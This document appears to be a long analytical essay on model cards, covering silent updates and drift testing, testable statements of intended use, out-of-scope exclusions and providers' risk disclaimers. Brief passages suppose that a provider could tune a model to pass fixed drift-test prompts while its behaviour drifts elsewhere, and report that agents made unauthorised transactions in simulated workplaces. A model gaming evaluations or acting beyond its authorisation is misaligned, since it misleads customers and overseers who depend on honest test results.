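
An outcome must be something a program or a person can record consistently. Abbas and colleagues use categories such as answering, declining and passing the request to a human, but warn that these don't capture changes in an answer's content. If the assistant starts telling shoppers that they have 14 days to return a coat when they have 30, the outcome is still recorded as answering. The retailer should therefore use finer categories: correct answer, wrong answer, declined, and passed to staff.

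Suppose 35 of the retailer's 500 test questions have different outcomes in a March run and a June run. Drift is 35/500, or 7%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, so the retailer also needs a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 500), or about 1.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 4.8% to 9.2%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small shares, gives 5.1% to 9.6%. The true figure is probably between about 5% and 10%.

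This doesn't yet show that the model changed, because language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The retailer needs to know how much two runs of the *same* version differ. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 using an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed, far more than chance variation would explain. A change of only 7% would have been within the June version's normal variation.

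If the retailer's two runs of the March version differed on 10 of the 500 questions, the baseline is 2%, with an interval from about 1% to 4%. That is clearly below 7%, so something has probably changed. If they differed on 30 questions, the baseline is 6% and the June result is little evidence of a change. The retailer should measure this baseline on the day it adopts the model, because it may not be able to request the old version after an update.

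Drift also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between the two 2023 versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the newer version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Suppose that 25 of the retailer's 35 changed answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The retailer would have good reason to think that the new version is about three percentage points less accurate at its task.

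### Choosing what to test

A single overall drift figure can hide a serious problem in one group of requests. Suppose 50 of the 500 questions are in Polish and 15 of the 35 changes are among them. Drift is then 30% for Polish questions and about 4% for the rest. The retailer might reasonably accept the update for most shoppers and keep the old version for those who write in Polish.

Chishti and colleagues recommend organising tests around the failures that would hurt the customer most. The customer writes down the behaviour it requires, tests each category separately and blocks an update if any category falls below its threshold. In one of their examples, 95% of generated programs must pass their tests, and all structured data must be correctly formatted.

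They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Login and database code stayed fairly stable between versions, while structured data changed more. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change, but ordinary randomness could explain a single failure. They also used the web version of Claude, which doesn't show the exact snapshot, and they chose their thresholds by intuition. The trial is a useful illustration of the method but provides little evidence of how often models change.

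Even a large company can choose tests that miss a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that made its coding tool worse while the underlying models and the API stayed the same. In one, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

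Problems that affect few requests are hard to catch. When Anthropic's first serving bug affected 0.8% of requests, a run of 500 tests would have hit it about four times on average, and four odd answers are easy to dismiss as chance. At 16%, the same run would have hit it about 80 times. These counts are averages, and some users saw nothing unusual even at the worst point. The retailer should therefore investigate clusters of complaints from shoppers even when its tests look normal.

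A reliable signal from the provider would make much of this work unnecessary. OpenAI has offered a field called `system_fingerprint` that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints over two months in 2026, using the same prompt and settings. The alias `gpt-4.1` returned 223 different fingerprints. Even the most stable name, the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37, and the most common of them accounted for only 18.8% of responses.

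The models' answers may not have changed each time the fingerprint did. OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and the researchers counted fingerprints without comparing answers. But a fingerprint that changes so often is useless to customers as a warning that the model has changed. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

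### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Checking 500 answers takes work, so a customer may want an easier test to run every day. One option is to send the same short prompt many times and see whether the mix of answers has changed, without having to grade them.

Suppose an engineer asks a model to name a colour 100 times in March and gets 70 blues, 20 greens and 10 reds. In June, the same prompt produces 50 blues, 35 greens and 15 reds. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the engineer mixes all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and measures how much the groups differ. Over thousands of repeats, the random groups differ at least as much as the March and June answers less than 2% of the time, so the model, or something around it, has probably changed.

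*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model's parameters are the same as before or that they have changed. A good test raises few false alarms, misses few real changes and costs little to run, but these aims conflict. If the retailer tests every day and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect three or four false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more real changes, unless the retailer paid for more requests.

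A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applied simple statistics to these logarithms and could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. In the colour example, the probability of "blue" might fall from 70% to 68%. An engineer would need thousands of answers to notice that from the text alone, but could see it almost directly in the probabilities. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these figures.

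A test this sensitive may also pick up changes that no shopper would notice. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the constant variation in how providers serve models could defeat methods that treat any difference in output as a new model. They also note that a provider that knows the test prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. That would matter more to a regulator with reason to distrust a provider than to a retailer, which is more likely to face an ordinary update or an accident.

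The two approaches work well together. The retailer could run the distribution test every day and the full set of 500 questions whenever that test detects a change. The questions are needed because the distribution test can't show whether refund answers are still correct, but they are too much trouble to run every morning.

### What the card owes the customer

Customers could do much less of this investigation if providers kept their cards up to date. A card should include or link to a change log that covers existing models as well as new ones. Eight of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* keep a log, but most use it mainly to announce launches and prices. Only two flag changes that affect safety, such as a model refusing more requests.

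A useful entry could be short. This one is invented:

> October 14, 2026. Model: example-2. We replaced the classifier that screens for payment fraud. The weights are unchanged. On 3,000 ordinary support questions, the share blocked rose from 0.3% to 1.1%. Customers who handle refunds should retest.

From this, the retailer can see what changed, when, and by how much on requests like its own, and which of its own tests to repeat. A description that said only "improved safety and reliability" would have left out these details.

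The card should also state in advance which changes will prompt the provider to retest the model. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, intended mainly for regulators, that would suit a card equally well. The last column of the table adds what a customer could do in each case.

| Trigger | What the provider does | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: test scores or refusals shift past a set threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeats the full evaluation | Treat it as a new model and repeat every test |
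| Drift: answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a set threshold | Updates the documentation | Run the 500 questions and inspect every changed answer |
| Component: the provider changes the system prompt, a classifier, the router, a tool or a similar part | Logs the change within a fixed period | Test the requests that the component affects |

The component trigger would help the retailer most, because it covers changes that can happen while the pinned model name stays the same. Anthropic adopted something similar for its coding tool after the problems of April 2026, and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt.

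Setting the thresholds is harder, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. A provider might promise to retest if refusals of harmless questions rise from 1% to 2%. To detect a rise that small four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 2,300 prompts for each version. Running that many would be inconvenient for a retailer but easy for a company that serves millions of requests. The provider might also tune its models to the fixed prompts and let behaviour drift elsewhere. Changing some of the prompts regularly would reduce this risk but make results harder to compare over time.

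The card should list the model's retirement date on each platform where customers can buy it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and after retirement, requests to the model fail. Customers of Claude Haiku 3 got 60 days, from February 19 to April 20, 2026, while customers of Claude Opus 3 got more than six months. The date can also differ by platform. Amazon Bedrock listed Claude Haiku 3 until September 10, 143 days after Anthropic retired it on its own API. A retailer using Bedrock that read only Anthropic's date might have rushed to switch models unnecessarily.

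## Stating what the model is for

A retailer needs to know whether the provider offers the model for answering shoppers' questions, even if it already knows exactly which model it would get and for how long. An intended-use statement should describe the work precisely enough that someone could design a test of it, and that a bad result would prove the statement wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model's intended uses could be "as broadly or narrowly defined as the developers intend". Their example was a model that recognises plants, either worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. A gardener in Poland could immediately rule out the regional version. They also expected the statement of intended use to give context for the statistics in the rest of the card, which works only if the tests cover the stated uses. For example, accuracy on plants from Oregon is weak evidence that a model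 will work for gardeners everywhere.

### Five details to settle before testing

| Detail | What the provider should specify | The retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What goes in and what should come out | Answers to questions about orders and refunds, based on the shop's written policy |
| Users | Who writes the requests, who reads the answers and what they know | Shoppers with no training |
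| Languages and input types | Which languages, and whether text, images, sound or files | English and Polish; short typed messages, some with a photo of a damaged item |
| Operating conditions | The system prompt, connected tools, length of conversation and so on | The refund policy in the system prompt, access to the order database, chats of up to ten messages |
| The human's part | Who checks the output before it has any effect | Nobody checks the answers, but staff approve every refund |

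A description of intended use can easily leave out the users' expertise. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes it in its template, along with the structure of the model's inputs and outputs. An engineer who reports a fault will usually paste in the error message, while a shopper may type only "wheres my stuff". A model tested only on messages like the engineer's might do much worse on the shopper's.

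Human review can determine whether an error rate is acceptable. Suppose the model gets a retailer's refund period wrong in 20 of every 1,000 answers. If staff read each answer first and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, five wrong answers reach shoppers. If nobody reads them, all 20 do. The model's score is the same in both cases, so the retailer can't judge the score without knowing whether the provider assumed staff would review the answers.

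The three-quarters also needs measuring, because busy staff may approve drafts without reading them carefully. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for the teams that build and deploy a system, including one about how they measure the success of the model and the people working together. Testing the model alone can't establish this.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

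Suppose a card contains the sentence "Helps teams work faster." Almost nothing could prove it wrong, since one team that saved a minute on one task would confirm it. The provider can make it testable in six steps:

1. **Name the task.** "Drafts replies to questions about orders and refunds." A tester now knows which questions to collect.
2. **Name the users.** The drafts are for support staff at online shops, who know the shop's rules and can spot some mistakes.
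3. **Set the languages and inputs.** The questions are in English or Polish, typed, and no longer than 200 words. A photo of a torn coat falls outside the statement.
4. **Set the conditions.** The shop supplies its refund policy in the system prompt, so the test should supply one too.
5. **Give the human a part.** A member of staff approves every reply before it goes out.
6. **Say what "faster" means.** Staff spend less time on each question than when they write the reply themselves, and send no more wrong replies. Without the second condition, staff could save time by approving everything.

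The finished statement might read:

> This model is for support staff at online shops. It drafts replies in English or Polish to typed questions of up to 200 words about orders and refunds, using the refund policy in the system prompt. Staff approve every reply. In our tests, staff spent less time per question with the drafts than without them, and they did not send more wrong replies.

To check the last sentence, the provider could assign questions at random to staff with and without the drafts. A few hundred questions would probably be enough to detect a large time saving, but detecting a rise in errors would take more. If 2% of replies are wrong without the drafts, the provider would need more than 1,100 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

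The new version is less attractive as advertising. It would disappoint the retailer, which wants an assistant that answers shoppers directly, but the retailer would learn this before building it.

Official forms don't always require this much detail. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes documentation criteria that follow the European Union's Model Documentation Form. Its examples of an intended use are "productivity enhancement", translation and customer support, the first of which is vague. The criterion also accepts a list of restricted or prohibited uses instead of a description of intended ones.

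### Models with no single purpose

Even a fairly narrow model can serve very different purposes. An object detector might help a car recognise pedestrians or help the police count people at a demonstration. A large language model has many more possible uses. Testing one on ten tasks, in twenty languages, with five types of input and three levels of human checking would involve 3,000 combinations, and 500 questions for each would come to 1.5 million. A large provider could run that many, but people would have to write good questions and decide on the right answers, and the combinations would still omit most of what customers do.

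The provider cannot assume that a good result in one setting will hold in another. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that a model that seems fair in one use may do harm in another, depending on whom it affects, what decision it feeds into and how the customer has built it into a larger system.

A provider could list only the uses it has evaluated. Each entry would then be supported by a result, but the list would depend on which benchmarks were available rather than on what customers want to do. The benchmark table on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has rows for coding, protein design, robotics and chart reading, among others, but none labelled customer support. The closest is probably "business workflows", where Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. The retailer can't tell from those figures how either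 model would handle a refund question. If the rule were applied strictly, Anthropic might have to leave customer support off the list even if the model were good at it.

Another response is to describe the use of a finished product, which usually has a clearer purpose than the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this distinction between ChatGPT, a product, and GPT-5, a model. Anthropic's September system card describes Claude Fable 5.1 as available for "general use". It describes Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, as scanning codebases for vulnerabilities and suggesting patches for human review. That description covers the task, the input, the output and the human's role.

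But a product description can be just as vague. OpenAI added an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", agents "built to handle everything". And the retailer is buying a model for its own product, which the provider has never seen.

### A second card, written by the customer

The most practical arrangement is for the provider to write a card about the model and the customer to write one about its own deployment.

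| Detail | Provider's card | Retailer's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact identifier and what it covers | The identifier the assistant requests, and the date the retailer adopted it |
| Task | Kinds of task tested, with results | Refund and order questions under this shop's policy |
| Users | The users assumed in the tests | The shop's own shoppers, including those who write in Polish |
| Languages and inputs | Results for each language and input type | Results on the shop's own messages |
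| Conditions | System prompt, tools and settings used in the tests | The shop's system prompt, order database and limits on conversation length |
| Human's part | How much checking the provider assumed | Which staff take over, and when |

Several proposals for the second card already exist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a checklist for firms that build hiring systems on someone else's model. The checklist includes the vendor, the model's name and version, how the firm configured or modified it, and the assumptions about the context of use that guided the design. Although the stakes are much lower for a retailer, it could fill in the same items in an afternoon.

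*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes four cards, covering the use case, the data, the model's development and its operation. The use case card describes how people did the work before and why a solution without AI would not be good enough. The question of why AI is needed came out of discussions with certification bodies. It is useful for the retailer, since a page showing the status of each order might deal with many of its customers' questions.

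*AI Cards* (2024) goes further by pairing a card for people with one that software can read. A firm with a dozen assistants could then search its cards to find every assistant that relies on a model about to be retired.

Models that anyone can download may need more than two cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template for models that are repeatedly modified and re-released while their documentation goes missing or out of date. If another firm has retrained an open model on medical conversations, the retailer needs to know what the original developer intended and what the second firm changed.

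Dividing the work creates a risk that the provider will tell customers to evaluate the model for their own use and leave all the testing to them. The retailer can test the model on its own refund policy, but it can't easily compare the model's Polish with its English across many tasks, which the provider can do once for all its customers.

### Use case cards

*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2023) adapts a format that software engineers have used for decades, the UML use case. UML is a standard set of diagrams for describing software, and a use case is something a person does with a system to reach a goal. Each card has a diagram and a table. In the diagram, a rectangle marks the edge of the system, ovals inside it show what the system does, and stick figures outside it represent the people and other systems involved. Blue ovals mark the functions that rely on AI.

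The table describes the use in words. For the retailer, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | A shopper who has placed an order opens the chat on the shop's website |
| Scope | Questions about orders and refunds; the assistant can look up an order, but only staff can issue a refund |
| Main user | The shopper |
| Other people affected | Support staff; anyone receiving the order as a gift |
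| Main steps | The shopper asks a question, the software finds the order, and the model answers from the refund policy |
| If something goes wrong | If the software finds no order, the assistant asks for the number again, then passes the chat to staff |
| Open issues, including foreseeable misuse | A shopper may invent an earlier promise to get a refund |
| Product type, safety function and area | Software service; no safety function; retail |

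The entry on what happens when something goes wrong is especially useful because a one-sentence statement of purpose usually covers only the cases that go well.

The researchers' example is a phone app that describes a scene aloud to a person with a visual impairment and names any friends it recognises. Drawing the diagram made them consider the strangers who would appear in the pictures. Filling in the application area then showed that face recognition would put the app in a high-risk category of the EU's draft AI Act, while assisting people with a disability would not by itself do so. To avoid that category, a provider would have to remove the face recognition, so it would be better to fill in the card before building the app.

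Hupont and colleagues asked 11 scientists who work on EU digital policy to assess three finished cards. On average, they rated the cards 4.09 out of 5 for being easy to understand and 3.82 for helping to assess legal risk. Five of the 11 thought an important field was missing. The ratings are encouraging but limited evidence, because the participants all had some experience of the AI Act. They were also reading cards, so the ratings don't show how well a retailer's engineer would write one.

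A provider couldn't write a use case card for everything a language model might do. The format is better suited to the customer's card and to products the provider sells for a specific purpose, such as Claude Security.

### What current documents tell a customer

Anthropic gives its clearest advice on a sales page. It describes Fable 5.2 as best for "ambitious, open-ended technical work" in coding, scientific research and finance, and recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. The retailer therefore has good reason to try Opus first. But Anthropic doesn't say there whether a support chat counts as everyday knowledge work, or whether it would expect staff to check the answers.

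The company's September system card adds that Claude produces only text and that its quality "varies by language". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is meant to prevent harm and promote responsible use. The retailer can learn from it whether a refund assistant is allowed, but not whether the model would do the job well.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra presents the model as leading in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. "Professional work" could cover almost any desk work. The system card opens with seven points about the safety of the launch. One that could matter to the retailer is that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in simulated workplaces. But a comparison with an older model doesn't show whether OpenAI would let Astra change shoppers' orders unsupervised.

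OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.5. Its system card, as quoted by the website 4o4-ai, lists writing code, researching online, analysing information and creating documents and spreadsheets. Those are recognisable tasks, but the quoted sentence doesn't cover languages, operating conditions or who checks the work.

Google DeepMind's September 2026 card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes the model as well suited to "users, developers, and enterprises", as the Gemini 3.5 Flash card did in May. Those categories cover nearly every customer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) recommends that model for "complex tasks", which gives the retailer little idea whether refund questions are too simple for it.

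Google is more precise about a narrower model. Google DeepMind (2026) states in the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 that the model is for robot reasoning, including understanding space and time and detecting whether a robot has completed a task. A warehouse operator could at least see that the model is relevant. But to learn its limitations, the operator has to go from this card to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, and then to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from the previous year.

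Customers who get an open model from a host may see only a paraphrase of the original statement. NVIDIA, which offers Google's Gemma 4, reports that Google's card describes "a broad intended-usage set", including content creation. The retailer should also read the original, since a host's summary may leave out important conditions.

### Tested, expected and excluded uses

Providers can reasonably object that a narrower statement of intended use may turn away buyers the model would have served well. If a card mentioned only coding, the retailer might drop the best support model on its shortlist. Providers also can't foresee every good use, and customers often find new ones by experiment.

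Mitchell and colleagues thought that publishing cards would also benefit providers, because customers could work out which model best suited their purpose. Anthropic's advice to start with Opus 5.5 shows that a company will sometimes steer buyers away from its most capable public model. But that advice is fairly easy for Anthropic to give because it sells both models, and it would lose the sale if it sent a customer to a competitor.

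A better reply is that a precise card doesn't have to be a short list of permitted jobs. The provider can give each use one of three marks:

| Mark | What the provider adds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | The test, its conditions and the result | Drafting English replies to refund questions for staff to approve |
| Expected but untested | The reason for expecting it to work, and what to check first | The same task in Polish, because the model did well on other Polish writing tasks |
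| Excluded | The reason | Issuing refunds without human approval |

The card should also state that any use not listed is untested. Otherwise, customers may take an omission as either a ban or permission. A museum that wants to use the model to write exhibit labels would then know that it can go ahead but will have to do the testing itself.

A provider could abuse the middle category by putting everything in it. Requiring a reason for each entry would discourage this a little, since "the model is highly capable" would be a weak reason for forty different uses. A card that listed two tested uses and forty expected ones would still show the retailer how much testing it had left to do.

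## Saying what the model is not for

A card may list drafting replies for staff to approve as an intended use without stating whether the model can also send replies by itself. Someone building a product will often take that silence as permission, even though it leaves the question open, especially when the unlisted use is similar to the listed one. The retailer's engineers would already have a model that writes good drafts, and they could remove the approval step with a small change to their code.

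Exclusions are most useful when they cover uses close to the intended one, because readers can rule out unrelated uses themselves. Mitchell and colleagues told makers to name technology that readers might easily confuse with the model, and related settings where they might try it. Makers should also recommend a better-suited model if they can. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) likewise describes out-of-scope uses as "easily confused with or highly related to" the intended ones.

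The smile detector's card rules out judging emotion because the labels recorded only appearance, so a nervous smile and a delighted one counted the same. A shop owner hoping to use the detector to measure customers' happiness can see from this explanation that a more accurate smile detector wouldn't help either.

The card for Jigsaw's toxicity classifier is less helpful because it gives no reason for its exclusion. It lists supporting human moderators as an intended use, but the classifier is "not intended for fully automated moderation". The scores are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether a person reads the comment before it is removed. A forum owner might guess that the exclusion comes from version 1's trouble with harmless comments about gay people, but can't tell whether that reason still applies to version 5.

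Mitchell and colleagues also gave two one-line examples. "Not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" sets a limit that a customer's software can check, and it would rule out most of what the retailer's shoppers type. The second example restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and directs readers to the same group's classifier for colour images.

### Failed, untested or forbidden

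Providers often use "out of scope" to mean three things. They may have tested the use and found the model does it badly, they may never have tested it, or a policy or law may forbid it however well the model performs. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Why the use is excluded | What the customer can do | How the provider could word it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and failed | Avoid the use, or work around the failure and test again | "Do not use this model to calculate refunds on discounted orders. It got 38 of 400 wrong in our tests. Calculate the amount in your own software and pass it to the model." |
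| Never tested | Test it before relying on it | "We have not tested this model on questions in Polish. Test it on your own questions first, or use example-3, which we have tested in Polish." |
| Forbidden | Stop, or ask the provider whether an exception exists | "Our usage policy forbids using this model to refuse a shopper credit unless a person makes the decision. Good test results do not change this. Staff may use it to summarise applications." |

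Confusing these categories can lead to serious mistakes. If the retailer read "untested" as "failed", it might drop Polish without trying it. If it read "forbidden" as "untested", it might spend a month testing the model on credit decisions and then lose its account despite excellent results.

The phrase "not intended for" fits all three cases, so it gives the customer very little information. It also lets a provider avoid disclosing a bad result. A provider that has seen the model miscalculate one refund in ten should report that, because "not intended for calculations" could just as easily mean that nobody has tested the model on them.

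Sometimes a provider has a strong argument against a use but hasn't tested the model for it. The smile detector's makers had no data on what people in the photographs felt, so they couldn't measure how well it judged emotion. Such a use is still untested, and the card should give the argument so that customers can judge it.

### What recent documents exclude

Documents from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contain all three kinds of exclusion, often side by side. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024) and Microsoft's *Phi 4 reasoning* describe models whose weights customers can download. So does the card for Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 and which the Hugging Face user arpecious reposted as *Optime 30B*.

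The other documents cover services that the provider runs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes "service cards", including *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) for a language model and *Amazon Nova Act* (2025) for an agent that operates a web browser. Microsoft's equivalents include a *Transparency Note* for Face API, a service that detects and recognises faces, and another for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure.

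| Document | Excluded or discouraged use | Kind | Failure named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 Scout | Anything illegal, or banned by the licence or usage policy | Forbidden | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 Scout | Languages other than the 12 listed | Probably untested | None |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | No particular use | None of the three | None |
| Microsoft, Phi 4 reasoning | Anything except mathematical reasoning | Untested | None |
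| arpecious, copy of the Muse Glimmer card | Anything illegal, or prohibited by the Apache 2.0 licence | Forbidden | None |
| AWS, Nova 2 Lite | Specialised advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance | Unclear | None |
| AWS, Nova Act | Surveillance, manipulative practices, unlawful decisions | Forbidden | None |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Open-ended content generation | Failed | Offensive or harmful text is more likely |
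| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Work that depends on current, accurate facts, with exceptions | Failed | No knowledge of recent events, other gaps, some errors |
| Microsoft, Face API | Ongoing surveillance | Failed | Does not work on large-scale live camera streams |
| Microsoft, Face API | Places where most people are under 18 or over 65 | Little tested | None |
| Microsoft, Face API | Use by or for state or local police in the US | Forbidden | None |

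A provider can ban a use without naming a failure, and it has no failure to report yet for a use it hasn't tested. But even the three entries marked "failed" describe the problem without giving a test or an error rate, so the customer has to take the provider's word for how serious it is.

The AWS entry on professional advice is the hardest to act on. AWS says Nova 2 Lite is "not designed to provide opinions or specialized advice" in those fields and that customers should not rely on it for professional guidance. AWS may have seen the model give bad advice, never tested it, or wanted to avoid lawsuits. The retailer's shoppers will ask whether they can return a faulty coat after the refund period, which in many countries is partly a legal question. An error rate on questions about consumer rights would help the retailer decide whether to pass those shoppers to staff.

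Language is another problem for the retailer. Polish isn't among Llama 4 Scout's 12 supported languages, so using the model in Polish is out of scope. Meta does allow developers to fine-tune it for other languages if they follow the licence and usage policy and take responsibility for safety. AWS lists more than 200 supported languages for Nova 2 Lite, but it optimised the model for only 15, and Polish isn't one of them. It intends the model's guardrails, which filter harmful content, only for those 15. Neither language list comes with a Polish test result, so the retailer can't conclude from AWS's longer list that Nova 2 Lite is the safer choice for Polish.

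In the out-of-scope field for Phi-4, Microsoft gives developers general advice instead of excluding specific uses. It tells them to consider the common limitations of language models, test for their own purpose and obey the law. The statement that Phi-4 is "not intended to support multilingual use" appears under a different heading, where a hurried reader could miss it. In *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, Microsoft's card for a related model, nearly the same advice appears under "Use Case Considerations", which is a more accurate heading.

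Microsoft had test results to support a proper exclusion for Phi-4. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. The score alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions, but either would be a problem for someone building a quiz app. Microsoft could have written, "Do not use this model to answer factual questions from memory. Give it the relevant documents instead."

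The card for Phi 4 reasoning has the opposite fault. One field states that Microsoft designed and tested the model "for math reasoning only", but the field for primary uses describes it as a building block for general-purpose systems. A customer could use these two fields to justify almost any decision.

The Muse Glimmer model card excludes uses that the Apache 2.0 licence prohibits, which rules out very little because the licence doesn't limit what people use the software for. The field also lists the lack of audio support, which a developer would discover at the first attempt. A more useful warning, that the model is not intended for people under 18, is in the list of limitations. In the reposted copy, the sentence about Meta's usage policy has the word "link" in brackets where the address should be.

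I think Microsoft's warning about relying on the model for accurate facts would be the most useful of these passages to the retailer. It gives reasons, such as the model's lack of information about events after its training, and it allows two exceptions. Customers can have people review the answers, or use the model to search their own documents once they have verified that it suits the task. The retailer's assistant answers from a written refund policy, so it could qualify under the second exception. From the warning, the engineers would know what to build and what to check, but not how many mistakes to expect.

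### Exclusions and usage policies

An exclusion in a model card should describe what the model does badly or what nobody has tested, whereas a usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. The two can differ completely. For example, Microsoft would forbid US police to use Face API even if it never misidentified anyone, while a retailer may be free to calculate refunds with a model that often gets them wrong.

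Test failures and policy restrictions also change for different reasons. A use that failed testing should stay on the card until a new version passes the test, but a provider can rewrite a policy at any time without touching the model. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* describes a revision to the code of conduct for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The restrictions had mainly covered US police, and the revision added a ban on real-time face recognition on mobile cameras by police anywhere. A customer who checked only for new model versions would have missed this change, because providers generally don't tie usage policies to versions.

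The legal force of an exclusion can also be hard to work out. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates its usage policy, so a customer who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Microsoft's Phi-4 card, however, states that nothing in it restricts the licence, so its warnings are only advice. Meta puts illegal use and unsupported languages in the same short paragraph, although illegal use could lead to prosecution, while using an unsupported language such as Polish might just produce awkward text.

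A card should therefore list banned uses separately from other out-of-scope uses, with a dated link to the full policy, so that the customer's lawyer and engineers can each find the list they need.

### Who carries the risk

A cynical reader could see these lists as a way to sell a model for a use while leaving the customer to pay when it goes wrong. That reader could cite Llama 4, which Meta intends for commercial use, including "assistant-like chat". Its licence provides the model "as is", disclaims fitness for a particular purpose unless the law requires otherwise, and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it. If the retailer's assistant promises a refund that isn't owed, the retailer bears the loss.

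Providers sometimes promote a use and warn against something very similar in the same document. AWS's main example for Nova Act is a benefits provider that automates the processing of health benefit applications. AWS rates the impact of an incorrect submission as high, and elsewhere tells customers to add human oversight and other safeguards to high-risk healthcare workflows. In the example, human resources staff finalise enrolments from the automated results, but under the listed steps they review only the cases that the agent escalates. If the agent put the wrong plan on a complete form, it might not escalate the case.

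Microsoft's note for the Azure OpenAI models has a similar conflict. It recommends the Computer Use model, which operates a keyboard and mouse, for filling in and submitting web forms. But it also advises customers to avoid irreversible or highly consequential actions, and its examples include sending an email and "directly interacting with outside services". Submitting a web form usually means interacting with an outside service, so a customer who followed this advice strictly could use the model to submit few forms.

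The case for such warnings is strongest for models that anyone can download. Once Meta has released the weights, it can't see what people do with them, stop misuse or recall copies. The card that arpecious reposted shows how easily a model can reappear under another name. Meta also has less contractual control over Muse Glimmer than over Llama 4. Willison (2026) welcomed the model's "clean Apache 2.0 license" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. But because the new licence has fewer terms, more depends on what people read in the card.

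Customers also have to take some responsibility, whoever hosts the model. AWS can't know the retailer's refund policy or how much harm a wrong answer would do, so it reasonably tells customers to test Nova 2 Lite on their own content and decide which errors matter most.

A provider can hand over responsibility fairly by stating what it has tested, as Meta does in the Llama 4 card. According to the card, Meta tested the model's understanding of up to five input images, and developers who want to use more should do additional testing. A developer who needs eight images for an insurance claim therefore knows where to begin testing, which the words "solely responsible" alone would not tell them.

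A general warning isn't enough from a provider that advertises a use and runs the service itself, because that provider could have tested the use or built in a safeguard. In the health benefits example, AWS could have had staff approve every form before the agent submits it. A provider can reasonably rely on a warning when it has no control over the model after release and the warning is specific enough to act on. A sweeping disclaimer may belong in the licence, but it shouldn't fill the field where customers look for known failures.

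### Backing an exclusion with more than words

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether written exclusions change what customers do. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues left for future work the question of how people interpret and use the information in cards.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether exclusions change engineers' decisions. Researchers could ask engineers to choose a model for an assistant and give half of them a card that excludes unsupervised replies. If 30% of engineers without the exclusion would let the model reply unsupervised, about 120 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. A second version could test whether adding a reason helps. I expect it would, because engineers under pressure to launch can easily dismiss "not intended for" without a reason.

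Some providers also back up their exclusions by controlling who gets access. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that new customers would have to apply to use face recognition. Face API's recognition features are now open only to customers that Microsoft manages and to approved partners, who select their uses from an approved list when they register. Customers don't need to register just to detect whether a picture contains a face. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* also required customers to provide meaningful human oversight and strong technical limits on inputs and outputs.

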